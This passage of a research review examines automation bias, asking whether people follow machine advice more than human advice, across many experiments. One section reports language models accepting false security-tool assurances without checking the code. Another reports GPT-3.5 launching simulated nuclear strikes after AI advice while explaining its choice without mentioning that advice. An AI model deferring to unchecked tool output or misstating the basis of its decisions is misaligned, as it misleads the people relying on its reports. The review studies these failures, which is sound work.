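Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that the pathologists deferred rationally because they were unsure of themselves. A sceptic could go further and doubt that people ever follow a machine they are confident is wrong.

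Their conceptual reply, that overtrust does not depend on confidence, justifies the label but doesn't explain the behaviour. They also offer a more persuasive example. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with such incomes, but defers to it anyway because it has generally been accurate.

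The officer does seem to have made a mistake by ignoring a specific reason to doubt the system in this case, and low confidence does not excuse it. The pathologists' AI had a similar weakness, because its developers had trained it on one set of breast cancer images and it performed poorly on many images from elsewhere. But the pathologists apparently did not know this. The officer's example therefore shows that deferring while unsure can be biased, but it does not show that the pathologists were biased when they deferred.

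The 2026 analysis helps test the objection, because the experts had rated their confidence on a five-point scale after each unaided estimate. More confident experts relied on the AI less, but the link was weak. Each point of confidence lowered the reliance score by 0.03, so the least and most confident experts would differ by only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050).

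If the experts had deferred mainly because they doubted themselves, one would expect a stronger link, but random changes between the two sessions would make any link look weaker. The analysis covered nearly all the aided estimates, so it does not show how confident the experts had been in the 38 cases that matter most, and they might have been unsure in nearly all of those.

By contrast, experts who were more confident after seeing the advice relied on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may increase reliance on it. Experts who moved close to the AI's estimate may also have felt surer because the two now agreed. Researchers who want to test whether confidence explains reliance therefore have to measure it before showing the advice.

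The accuracy of that confidence matters too. A pathologist who feels unsure about an image but is nearly always right about similar ones would be mistaken to defer to a less accurate system. The mistake would come from underestimating themselves rather than overestimating the machine.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would establish that participants had understood the contrary evidence before they decided. Eye-tracking can show where they looked, but researchers should also ask some of them to report what the gauge or reference showed. If a participant correctly reports that the gauge shows no fire and then follows the fire alarm anyway, a failure to look at the gauge or notice its reading can't explain the decision.

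Participants should also give an answer and rate their confidence immediately before receiving the advice, not two weeks earlier. Because committing to an answer can make people defend it, another group should receive the advice without answering first. A third group should answer twice with no advice, to show how often people change their minds anyway. The advice should recommend inaction as often as action.

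Finally, some participants should believe that the same advice comes from a person with the same stated accuracy. The main possible results would then support different explanations.

| Result when the advice is wrong | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Errors fall to the unaided rate once people can report the contrary evidence | Saved effort |
| Errors remain, mostly among people with good reason to doubt their own answer, and are equally common with a human adviser | Sensible reliance or ordinary advice-following |
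| Errors remain among people who had good reason for confidence, and are more common with a machine | Excessive trust in machines |

Waiting for participants to look up the evidence themselves would be inefficient. Suppose that, after reading it, 40% of people still follow a machine and 30% still follow a human. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 350 independent cases for each adviser in which people read the evidence. If people opened it as rarely as the students with faulty alerts did, researchers would need about 2,300 cases for each adviser to get that many. Showing the evidence to a randomly chosen half of the participants would require far fewer cases and prevent the results from depending on what kind of person chooses to check.

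Interpreting any errors that remain requires a comparison with a human adviser, because anchoring, self-doubt and caution could all make people follow advice they have reason to reject, whoever gives it. Neither the prescribing experiment nor the pathology experiment included a human adviser.

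## Do operators follow a machine more than a human who gives the same advice?

Several experiments have tested this by giving people the same advice, labelled as coming from either a machine or a human, in tasks with checkable answers, such as screening luggage or identifying aircraft. On average, the machine label makes little difference. The adviser's stated competence sometimes matters more, and it can also change how people respond to the machine label.

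### Novice and expert advisers

An adviser's pedigree is its stated expertise, such as novice or expert. The students in Dzindolet's study compared a machine with another student, so their expectations may have reflected the adviser's pedigree as well as whether it was a machine or a human.

In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had participants screen airline luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid. The study also varied the adviser's pedigree by describing it as a novice or an expert. The advice was highly accurate for some participants and less accurate for others. Madhavan published this research with Douglas Wiegmann in 2007, and later work on pedigree builds on it.

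Participants depended more on the novice machine than on the novice human. With experts, the preference could reverse. When the expert machine made errors, participants' compliance with it dropped significantly relative to the expert human. This fits the idea that people expect machines not to make mistakes, and suggests that this expectation is strongest when the machine is described impressively. People have less trust to lose in a novice machine, and they may assume that even new software is better than a human beginner.

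Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. Suppose people accept wrong advice 40% of the time from a novice machine and 30% from a novice human, but 35% from an expert machine and 45% from an expert human. Averaged over novices and experts, the rate is 37.5% for both machines and humans. The source would appear to have no effect, although the label changed the acceptance rate by ten percentage points for both novices and experts.

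Participants also reported more trust in automation than in humans throughout, even though they relied less on the expert machine after its errors, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the reversal.

An adviser's described expertise can mislead people even when the adviser is always a machine. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) had 115 participants search simulated radar images for hidden military targets with advice from a machine described as either a novice or an expert. Participants were more likely to report targets that were not there when the machine was described as an expert. The machine's description and stated confidence had the most influence when the images were poor, which is also when people have the best reason to rely on an adviser.

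People may judge advice by the amount of data behind it, much as they judge it by the adviser's pedigree. *Whose Wisdom?* (2025) examined people's snap judgements of a machine-learning algorithm and of the "wisdom of the crowd", which combines many people's answers, and varied how much data each used. A crowd's answers come from humans but do not depend on any one person's ability, so a preference for an algorithm that used the same amount of data would be harder to explain by doubts about a single fallible adviser.

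### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

The largest of these experiments is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

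Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds, with feedback after each, and got an average of 2.65 right, barely better than guessing. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft before answering. In about eight rounds in nine, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. In the rest, their first answer stood.

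Horowitz and Kahn labelled the recommendation as coming from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others as "still undergoing testing". The wording was otherwise identical. They randomised whether the recommendation was right or wrong regardless of the label, so a well-tested adviser was no more accurate than one still in testing. Since respondents got no feedback in the test rounds, the experiment measured the effect of their prior assumptions about each adviser.

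Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds where the adviser agreed with them. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the adviser will disagree in about half the rounds, however skilled the respondent is. If almost nobody changed an answer the adviser agreed with, respondents switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

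Respondents switched most often for the human analyst when the advisers were well tested, but more often for the AI when the advisers were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a human analyst who is still learning. Madhavan's participants similarly preferred the novice machine.

The reversal must be small, however. Write A and H for the switching rates with AI and human advisers. The human's lead among well-tested advisers plus the AI's lead among advisers still in testing is

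(H tested − A tested) + (A untested − H untested) = (H tested − H untested) − (A tested − A untested)

The right side is the effect of the "well tested" label on human advice minus its effect on AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn's regressions, which adjust for respondents' characteristics, estimate these effects at 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. The difference is about zero and, given the standard errors, is unlikely to exceed about one point, so the two leads together are probably no larger than that.

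Another of their regressions, in which the AI label raises switching by 4.5 points, may overstate the preference for machines. It uses all 90,160 rounds, including the 10,000 or so in which nobody could switch. If those rounds count as decisions not to switch, they lower the switching rate for everything that is not AI advice. This alone would produce an apparent AI effect of about 4 points, even if people switched equally often for human and AI advice. The real source effect would then be about half a point, which is tiny compared with a switching rate of 23%.

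Skill made more difference. Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice over 25% of the time, however much the AI had been tested. Those with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. But they switched about 24% of the time for a well-tested human, so the most skilled respondents seem to have preferred the human expert. Skilled people have more reason to consider how good the adviser is than people who know they are guessing, who have little to lose by taking anyone's advice.

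### How knowledge of AI relates to reliance

The curve in Horowitz and Kahn's title describes how they expected reliance on AI to change with knowledge of it. People who know nothing about AI would avoid its advice, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would use it appropriately. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

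They combined knowledge, experience and familiarity into an index of "AI background" from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions tested knowledge. Other questions covered experience, such as programming or using AI applications, and familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the lowest level of background, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

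The fall at the top is less certain than the rise. The model's coefficients give 16% only at an index score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where they give about 19%. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of them predicted switching rises with AI background. The unadjusted rates peaked earlier, near the average score of 0.23.

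More switching doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias, because the curve counts both switches that correct a mistake and switches that abandon a right answer. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at respondents with low practice scores who switched after AI advice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches corrected a mistake, and the share rose to nearly 70% among those with more. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps people use AI advice, although people who know more about AI may also have been better at the task.

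The curve also covers only rounds with an AI adviser. People with a moderate background in AI might be more willing to take advice from any adviser. To show that their reliance was specific to machines, the researchers would have needed a matching curve for human advice from the same respondents.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table gives each group's switching rate.

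| Description of the adviser | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

These rates are about half the paper's overall figures for rounds with advice, which are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, possibly because they use a larger denominator or leave out some switches. The labels can still be compared if the rate was calculated the same way for each.

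Among the cadets, the switching rate differed by 3.9 percentage points depending on the stated testing and by 0.4 points depending on the source, and only the first difference was statistically significant. But with roughly 1,000 rounds for each source, the data are compatible with a source effect of up to about 2.5 points, which would be substantial when the switching rate is only 6%. Neither label had a statistically significant effect on the civilians. Both groups switched most often for the well-tested AI, so the human expert's lead in the full survey did not appear here.

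Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets pay attention to signs that an adviser deserves confidence. That seems a fair description of how the cadets responded to the labels. Switching more often for a well-tested adviser was a sensible rule, but it could not help in this experiment because the labels did not predict accuracy.

The researchers also counted two kinds of mistake in the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could check the answer against a guide. One was following wrong advice, which they called "automation bias", and the other was rejecting right advice, which they called "algorithm aversion".

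| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first two rows both describe commission errors. The rates in the first row are lower because they include the rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make such an error. The regression uses only rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, so its estimates are about twice as high. It also adjusts for differences between the two groups.

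The third row is more misleading. It shows respondents rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds. Since the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, that would mean they rejected its correct advice about 90% of the time. The only plausible explanation is that the count includes everyone who did not switch answers. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then got the same answer from the AI would count as averse to algorithms.

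The two groups could therefore differ despite their equal rates. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If each group was as accurate in the easier test rounds as in practice, cadets corrected about half of their initial mistakes after right advice, and civilians only about a fifth. Under the same assumption, cadets abandoned about 10% of their initially right answers after wrong advice, and civilians about 35%. These figures are rough because time pressure and obscured features may have changed people's accuracy. But they suggest that cadets may have been better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, a difference that can't be seen in the published rates for algorithm aversion.

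The civilians may also have had good reason to switch more readily, since on average they did little better than guessing in the practice rounds. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five images is a crude measure of skill.

The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, while the cadets took part in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Women made up 57% of the civilians and 28% of the cadets, and more of the cadets were studying science or engineering. The cadets also received a little course credit for finishing the survey. Most importantly, nobody assigned people to West Point at random, so its training may have had no effect on their errors. In the regression, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that the cadets did better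 because they knew more about AI.

Kahn and colleagues counted these errors only for AI advice. Their results show that the cadets were harder for an AI to mislead, but they might have been just as hard for a human analyst to mislead.

### Officials and advice that fits a stereotype

In two experiments on public administration, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert.

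The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice. This bias can make a decision aid harmful even if people don't defer to machines more than to humans. An official who wants to make a prejudiced decision can cite advice that supports it and overrule advice that doesn't, whether the advice comes from an algorithm or an expert.

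In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, the source again made no significant difference, but selective adherence did not appear. The researchers ran it shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials may also be less prone to selective adherence than the participants in the earlier experiment, or the earlier result may have been a fluke.

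A related experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. This is evidence against blind obedience to machines. It is weaker evidence of whether the system influenced the officers, because they might have acted the same way without advice they already agreed with. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so officers may treat a colleague's suggestions the same way.

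### Language models that rely on tools

Language models can be in the operator's position too. Many systems for finding security flaws give a language model the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether the models notice when this output is wrong. In total, they used eleven model configurations from four companies and 916 pairs of code snippets, each pair made up of a version with a security flaw and a repaired version.

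Liu and Gao kept the code the same and changed the analyser's notes. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances (a missing safety check was described as present) or false alarms (an existing check was described as missing). A model could refute both kinds of false note by reading the code.

False assurances made deepseek-chat, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, less accurate, while false alarms made it more accurate. It found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, its accuracy on the repaired code rose from 67% to 79%. The alarm directed the model to the relevant line, where it usually found the check that was supposedly missing. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%.

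Showing that code lacks a check is harder than showing that it has one, so the model might have been unable to refute the false assurances. When Liu and Gao tested this by asking it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from whether the model checked a claim, although it was still somewhat less likely to refute all the false assurances about a piece of code than all the false alarms.

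The pattern held in a further test on seven other models. On average, false assurances shifted their verdicts toward the claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. The exception was one model that called nearly everything flawed, whichever kind of note it received.

This resembles the omission errors people make when an aid gives no alert. The similarity is weaker for alarms. In the prescribing experiment, many medical students acted on false alarms even after opening the page that contradicted them, whereas false alarms never significantly reduced any model's accuracy. The models were given the code and had no other task, so they could easily check an alarm.

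Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. On new code, adding a separate verification step that listed the claims the code contradicted raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by about half as much, and that gain could be due to chance.

None of this shows that language models favour machines. Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes compared with true ones, but they did not present the same notes as the work of a human programmer, so the models might have accepted a human's false assurances just as readily.

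### When the label matters

Much of this evidence makes sense if people treat "machine" as a clue to how competent an adviser is. The clue should matter most when they know little else. Dzindolet's students expected the machine to be right 93% of the time and the person 77%, a gap of 16 points. Suppose that such an expectation carries as much weight as ten past cases, and that the students then learn that each adviser was right in 80 of its last 100 cases. Their new estimates would be

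machine: (9.3 + 80) / 110 = 81.2%

human: (7.7 + 80) / 110 = 79.7%

The gap falls to 1.5 points, even though no one gives up their belief about machines in general. A vague phrase such as "extensive testing" should reduce the gap less than an actual record does, and it will not reduce the gap at all among people who ignore it, as the matched civilians apparently did.

This reasoning leaves out the label's effect on what people conclude from an adviser's mistakes. After errors, Madhavan's participants relied less on an expert machine than on an expert human. Experiments that give no feedback on the advice, including both aircraft studies, cannot detect this effect. So even if a short survey finds a small source effect, the effect could be larger, in either direction, after people have worked for months with an adviser whose mistakes they discover.

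People may also give less weight to an adviser's stated competence when they cannot check the answer before acting. *Who's the real expert here?* found that participants choosing a route for a military convoy trusted the human adviser more than the machine unless the machine was described as far more competent.

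## Does the adviser's identity matter more in strategic decisions?

The value of strategic advice depends on other people's behaviour, and the person receiving it usually has to act before finding out whether it was right. A commander choosing a convoy route, for example, cannot check beforehand which road is safe, because that depends partly on what the enemy does.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes a 2002 mid-air collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The planes' automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but the second ignored his system's instruction to climb and followed an air traffic controller, who told him to descend. Each pilot could descend safely only if the other climbed, so neither could judge his advice without knowing whose advice the other would follow.

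### What changes when there is little to check

Checking advice is worthwhile only if the check has a reasonable chance of revealing a mistake. For strategic advice, that chance is often close to zero. A map of past attacks or a partner's record helps predict what people will do next, but rarely well enough to show that an adviser is wrong. If d is zero, checking is never worthwhile, however large the loss L. Many mistakes that follow from strategic advice are therefore not automation bias in the narrow sense, because no available information contradicted the advice.

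People also learn slowly how good a strategic adviser is. Suppose an adviser is right either 80% or 60% of the time, and both seem equally likely at first. If the true figure is 80%, it takes an average of about 33 outcomes for the odds to favour 80% by 20 to 1. A luggage screener with prompt feedback could see that many in an hour, while a general may not make that many comparable decisions in a career. The general also can't tell from a convoy's safe arrival what would have happened if it had taken another road.

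Responsibility also matters more in strategic decisions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that leaders who adopt a machine's recommendation and lose a war could face anything from censure to removal from office. Leaders might prefer a human adviser if following one reduced the blame they faced. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, provide slight evidence that it would. Observers held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed AI advice rather than human advice, but punished them no more severely.

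Finally, a leader needs other people to go along with the plan. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models an organisation whose revenue depends both on whether each decision suits the outside world and on whether the decisions fit together. A stripped-down version is

value of a plan = α × P(plan is right) + γ × P(others act in line with it)

where α and γ are the importance of each part. Suppose they are equally important (α = γ = 1). A machine's plan has an 80% chance of being right and a 50% chance that others will follow it, while both figures are 70% for a human's plan. The machine's plan is worth 1.3 and the human's 1.4, so a sensible leader would choose the human's plan despite thinking it less likely to be right. This would be a source effect without any bias in the leader. Gans assumes, however, that people find AI less credible in matters of judgement, and does not test it.

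### What each view of automation bias predicts

If people follow machines to save effort, they should rely more on any adviser when checking is difficult. Advice should therefore have a large effect on strategic decisions, and the effect should be the same whether the adviser is a machine or a human. High stakes might reduce this reliance by making people willing to think harder.

The overtrust view predicts a source effect, but its direction depends on what people believe machines are good at. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis in psychology, cites research in which people favoured AI advice on technical and analytical tasks and human advice on relationships and social tasks. Labelling advice as machine-generated should then make people trust it more when a strategic problem looks like data analysis and less when it seems to require understanding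 people. Since the machine's mistakes come to light slowly, either belief could persist for a long time.

If reliance on advice is mostly sensible, people should follow whichever adviser seems more accurate. Without a track record, they have to judge accuracy from other clues, such as the adviser's stated expertise or whether the adviser is labelled as a machine.

### Choosing a route for a convoy

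Several experiments have used a computer task called Convoy Leader, in which participants choose a route through hostile territory. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) gave 40 participants guidance from a human and information from an automated map, and varied the risk of attack along the routes. Participants relied less on the human when the risk was high, which Lyons and Stokes take to suggest greater reliance on the automation. However, participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each.

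This is doubtful evidence of a preference for machines. In the version that Pearson and colleagues used, the map showed where bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active. Its recommendation was only implicit, in that one route had the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory nearby. The human adviser was an intelligence officer who recommended another route in a 30-second video, based on separate information. Participants could see why the map's route looked safe, but they had to take the officer's word for his. If Lyons and Stokes's high-risk scenarios put more visible threats on the map, participants may have relied less on the human because of those threats, whether or not a machine had produced the map.

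Pearson and colleagues also object that the earlier study was small and that the human's recommendations may have been inconsistent across scenarios. In their own experiment, 126 students each made one choice and then rated their trust in each source. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but perceived risk had no significant relation to trust in the map. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, though the workload questionnaire had poor reliability.

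These are correlations between answers students gave after choosing a route. Danger may make people turn to other humans, or students who found the officer convincing may have taken the danger more seriously. The two trust questionnaires had different questions, so their scores cannot show which source students trusted more overall.

The two studies need not contradict each other, because Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded people's choices, while Pearson and colleagues measured feelings about risk and trust. Voorter cites a study by Chua and colleagues in which people preferred AI advice more strongly for riskier decisions. This agrees with Lyons and Stokes, but it's still unclear whether danger generally makes people more or less likely to rely on machines.

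*Leading the Convoy* compared 126 students, apparently the same ones, with 29 experienced soldiers from US special operations forces. The soldiers were more likely than the students to choose the route that neither the map nor the officer recommended. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed either source.

One possible reason is that the soldiers were thinking about the enemy. Insurgents who can guess which road looks safest might wait there, so a route that looks worse on the map may be better in practice. This is conjecture, and the difference may be unstable because there were so few soldiers. The soldiers also reported perceiving less risk than the students did, but that comparison is doubtful because the students' average and standard deviation for perceived risk (4.52 and 1.79) are identical to those Pearson and colleagues give for students' general tendency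 to trust. A measure is probably mislabelled in one of the two reports.

*Who's the real expert here?* provides the best convoy evidence on the adviser's identity. It varied the stated expertise of both the human and the machine, and found the same preference for the human adviser mentioned earlier. Only a far more expert machine could overcome that preference. Trust ratings also strongly predicted whose advice people followed, so the difference wasn't limited to questionnaire answers.

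However, asking people to choose between two advisers can make a small preference look large. Suppose everyone believes that the human is right 80% of the time and the machine 78%. When the two disagree, everyone should follow the human. If each person had received advice from only one of them, people would have followed the human and the machine about equally often. This may partly explain why the convoy experiments found a clear preference while the aircraft-identification experiments, which gave people one adviser at a time, found almost none. The machine had to be described as far more expert to overcome the preference, which suggests that the preference was not tiny, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much weight participants gave to the descriptions.

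### Advice about whether to trust a stranger

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Trust and reliance on AI*, using a game played for money. They report that merely knowing that advice came from an AI caused people to rely on it too much. People followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed them and sometimes harmed others.

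*Overtrust in Algorithms*, an earlier outline by the same researchers (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), describes the game. Two players play one round. The first either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to the second, in which case the experimenters triple it. The second player then keeps everything or returns half. If the first player hands over €10, the second receives €30, and the first ends up with either €15 or nothing. Handing over the money therefore earns the first player more on average than keeping it only if the chance of getting half back is above two-thirds.

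In one round, the first player receives advice that is based on the second player's past decisions and appears to come from either an expert or a generative AI system. Nobody can verify the advice in advance, because the second player has not yet decided. The researchers therefore treat following advice that goes against one's intuition as a sign of overtrust. A group that sees the same history without advice shows what most people would do.

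Suppose a player sees a one-in-three chance that the partner will return the money, and the adviser recommends handing it over. To justify doing so, the advice has to raise the odds of a return from 1:2 to 2:1, a fourfold increase. An adviser that is equally accurate about trustworthy and untrustworthy partners must be right at least 80% of the time to achieve this. Players had no experience of the adviser that could support such confidence, but some may have reasonably thought that an expert or an AI system would be better than they were at interpreting a partner's history.

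The researchers must compare the AI label directly with the expert label to show that the AI label itself caused the over-reliance. It would not be enough to find that AI-labelled advice had a statistically significant effect on behaviour and expert-labelled advice did not. For example, suppose the AI label raises cooperation by 20 percentage points over no advice and the expert label raises it by 12, each with a standard error of 8. Only the first increase is statistically significant. But if the three groups are of similar size, the difference between the two labels is 8 points with a standard error of about 8, which could easily be due to chance.

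Voorter reports that participants in the study by Klingbeil and colleagues followed ChatGPT's advice more often than human advice, including an expert's. However, Voorter does not give a statistical test of that difference, and the study's abstract describes only the effect of AI advice. The evidence that the label alone made people over-rely on advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that they followed bad advice.

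Voorter's own experiment compared labels directly, using a simplified version of the game. In it, 71 people, mostly young psychology students, saw a summary of a partner's last three moves. Each played 16 rounds with advice labelled as ChatGPT's and 16 with advice labelled as another participant's. Neither the label (p = 0.551) nor time pressure significantly affected how often they followed the advice, and the estimated rates were all between 41% and 42%.

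This failure to replicate is useful but does not settle the question. Voorter had calculated that the experiment needed at least 104 people. The published intervals around the estimated rates run from about 2% to 95%, so the statistical model may have fitted the data poorly. The human adviser was another participant, not an expert. With only two options, people may agree with advice about half the time even if they ignore it, so possibly neither adviser had much influence.

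### Launching a nuclear strike

The stakes were much higher, though imaginary, in an undergraduate thesis summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao asked 113 people to respond to five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean attack and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that Tao had written but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data.

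After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the AI adviser put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The table shows the share of participants who launched the strike, with counts inferred from the percentages and the total of 113.

| Participants' experience of the AI adviser | Launched in the fifth crisis |
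|---|---|
| It had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| It had made one serious mistake | 9.1% (4 of 44) |
| No AI adviser | 8.8% (3 of 34) |

Reliable advice raised the launch rate by 22.6 percentage points. The groups were small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 points, and even a 5-point increase would be alarming in a real crisis.

Across the five crises, participants tended to strike when they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. To reach that point, someone whose own estimate was 20% would have had to rely heavily on the AI, giving its estimate of 67% a weight of about 0.87. Some participants may have simply followed the AI's recommendation. Its perfect record in four crises was a reason to take it seriously, but a very weak basis for starting a nuclear war, especially since its assessment used only the indicators that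 participants could see.

The experiment shows that the advice swayed participants, but not whether its source mattered, because nobody received the same assessment from a human. Tao acknowledges this limitation and says that a credible human might have swayed participants just as much.

The drop after one failure does not fit well with a preference for machines that holds regardless of experience, either. The earlier failure was also an unreasonably high risk assessment, so people who had seen it had good reason to suspect another. They might have been just as suspicious of an analyst who had raised a false alarm.

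Tao gave the same crises to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without AI advice, but after reliable advice GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation described the warning data as high-risk and did not mention the AI adviser. These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2022 and 2023 and later ones may respond very differently. The runs also included no human adviser for comparison.

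### What senior officers say they would trust

The people who advise on real wars may be harder to sway than Tao's participants, most of whom reported no significant expertise. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate each feature's effect. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's account of what appears to be the same research, mentions nine features, covering how the military uses the AI, what results and who oversees it.

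Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

The results suggest that officers distinguish between good and bad uses of AI, at least when they have time to consider them. But the officers reported how much they trusted different kinds of AI, not whether they would follow its advice in practice. The airline pilots in the 1998 study also knew the right rule, but they broke it when a false fire message appeared. Lushenko compared AI systems only with one another, so the results don't rule out that the officers would have wanted similar safeguards for a human adviser.

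### When competitors receive advice too

In a market, people can also use advice to judge what their competitors are likely to do. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues tested this with 107 people who set prices in groups of three (*Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, 2025). Whoever set the lowest price earned that amount, and the others earned nothing. Some participants received an algorithm's price recommendations, which averaged 55 on a scale from 10 to 100.

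Suppose all three receive the recommendation 55. If they all follow it, they tie and earn about 18 each. Someone who expects the other two to follow it can charge 54 and earn the full 54. The advice helps this person predict what the others will do, even though following it would be a mistake.

People who received individual recommendations initially set prices about 7 units higher than people without advice. Showing everyone in a group the same recommendation produced no such increase. Prices fell under both kinds of advice as people learned to undercut one another, and people rarely set prices above the recommendation. With individual advice, they did so in 3.6% of cases, compared with the 10.8% expected if they had ignored the advice. They seem to have used the recommendation as an upper limit long after they stopped following it.

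In a second experiment, 129 people chose how much to produce. Three firms each pursuing their own interest would settle at 24.75 units apiece, but their combined profit would be highest at 16.5 apiece. By these figures, each firm would earn about a third more at the lower quantity, but one firm could then raise its profit by about another third by producing 33 units while the others stayed at 16.5. An algorithm that recommended lower output led to sustained underproduction and higher profits.

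It is hard to call this automation bias, because following the advice made the firms richer at their customers' expense. Rebholz and colleagues compare the result to the case of RealPage, whose software allegedly helped many large American landlords raise rents together.

Neither experiment included a human adviser, and a consultant who advised every firm could presumably have had the same effect. A machine label might still sensibly matter, because people may assume that a popular program gives competitors similar advice, which they would not assume about a private consultant. Whether they reason this way is untested.

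People can also reject useful strategic advice. In Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, participants who played rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm's help often relied on it too little, particularly after early errors. This mistake is easy to make because the game involves so much luck. Random play wins a third of rounds, so an algorithm that won 45% would be excellent, but it would still fail to win either of the first two rounds about 30% of the time.

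### A chatbot that argues for the wrong fund

The largest difference between machine and human advisers comes from an investment experiment with 3,700 participants. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, investors first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end. The other charged 6 units and 3%. For each period's investment x, what remains after fees is proportional to

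(x − 2) × 0.91 for one fund, and (x − 6) × 0.97 for the other

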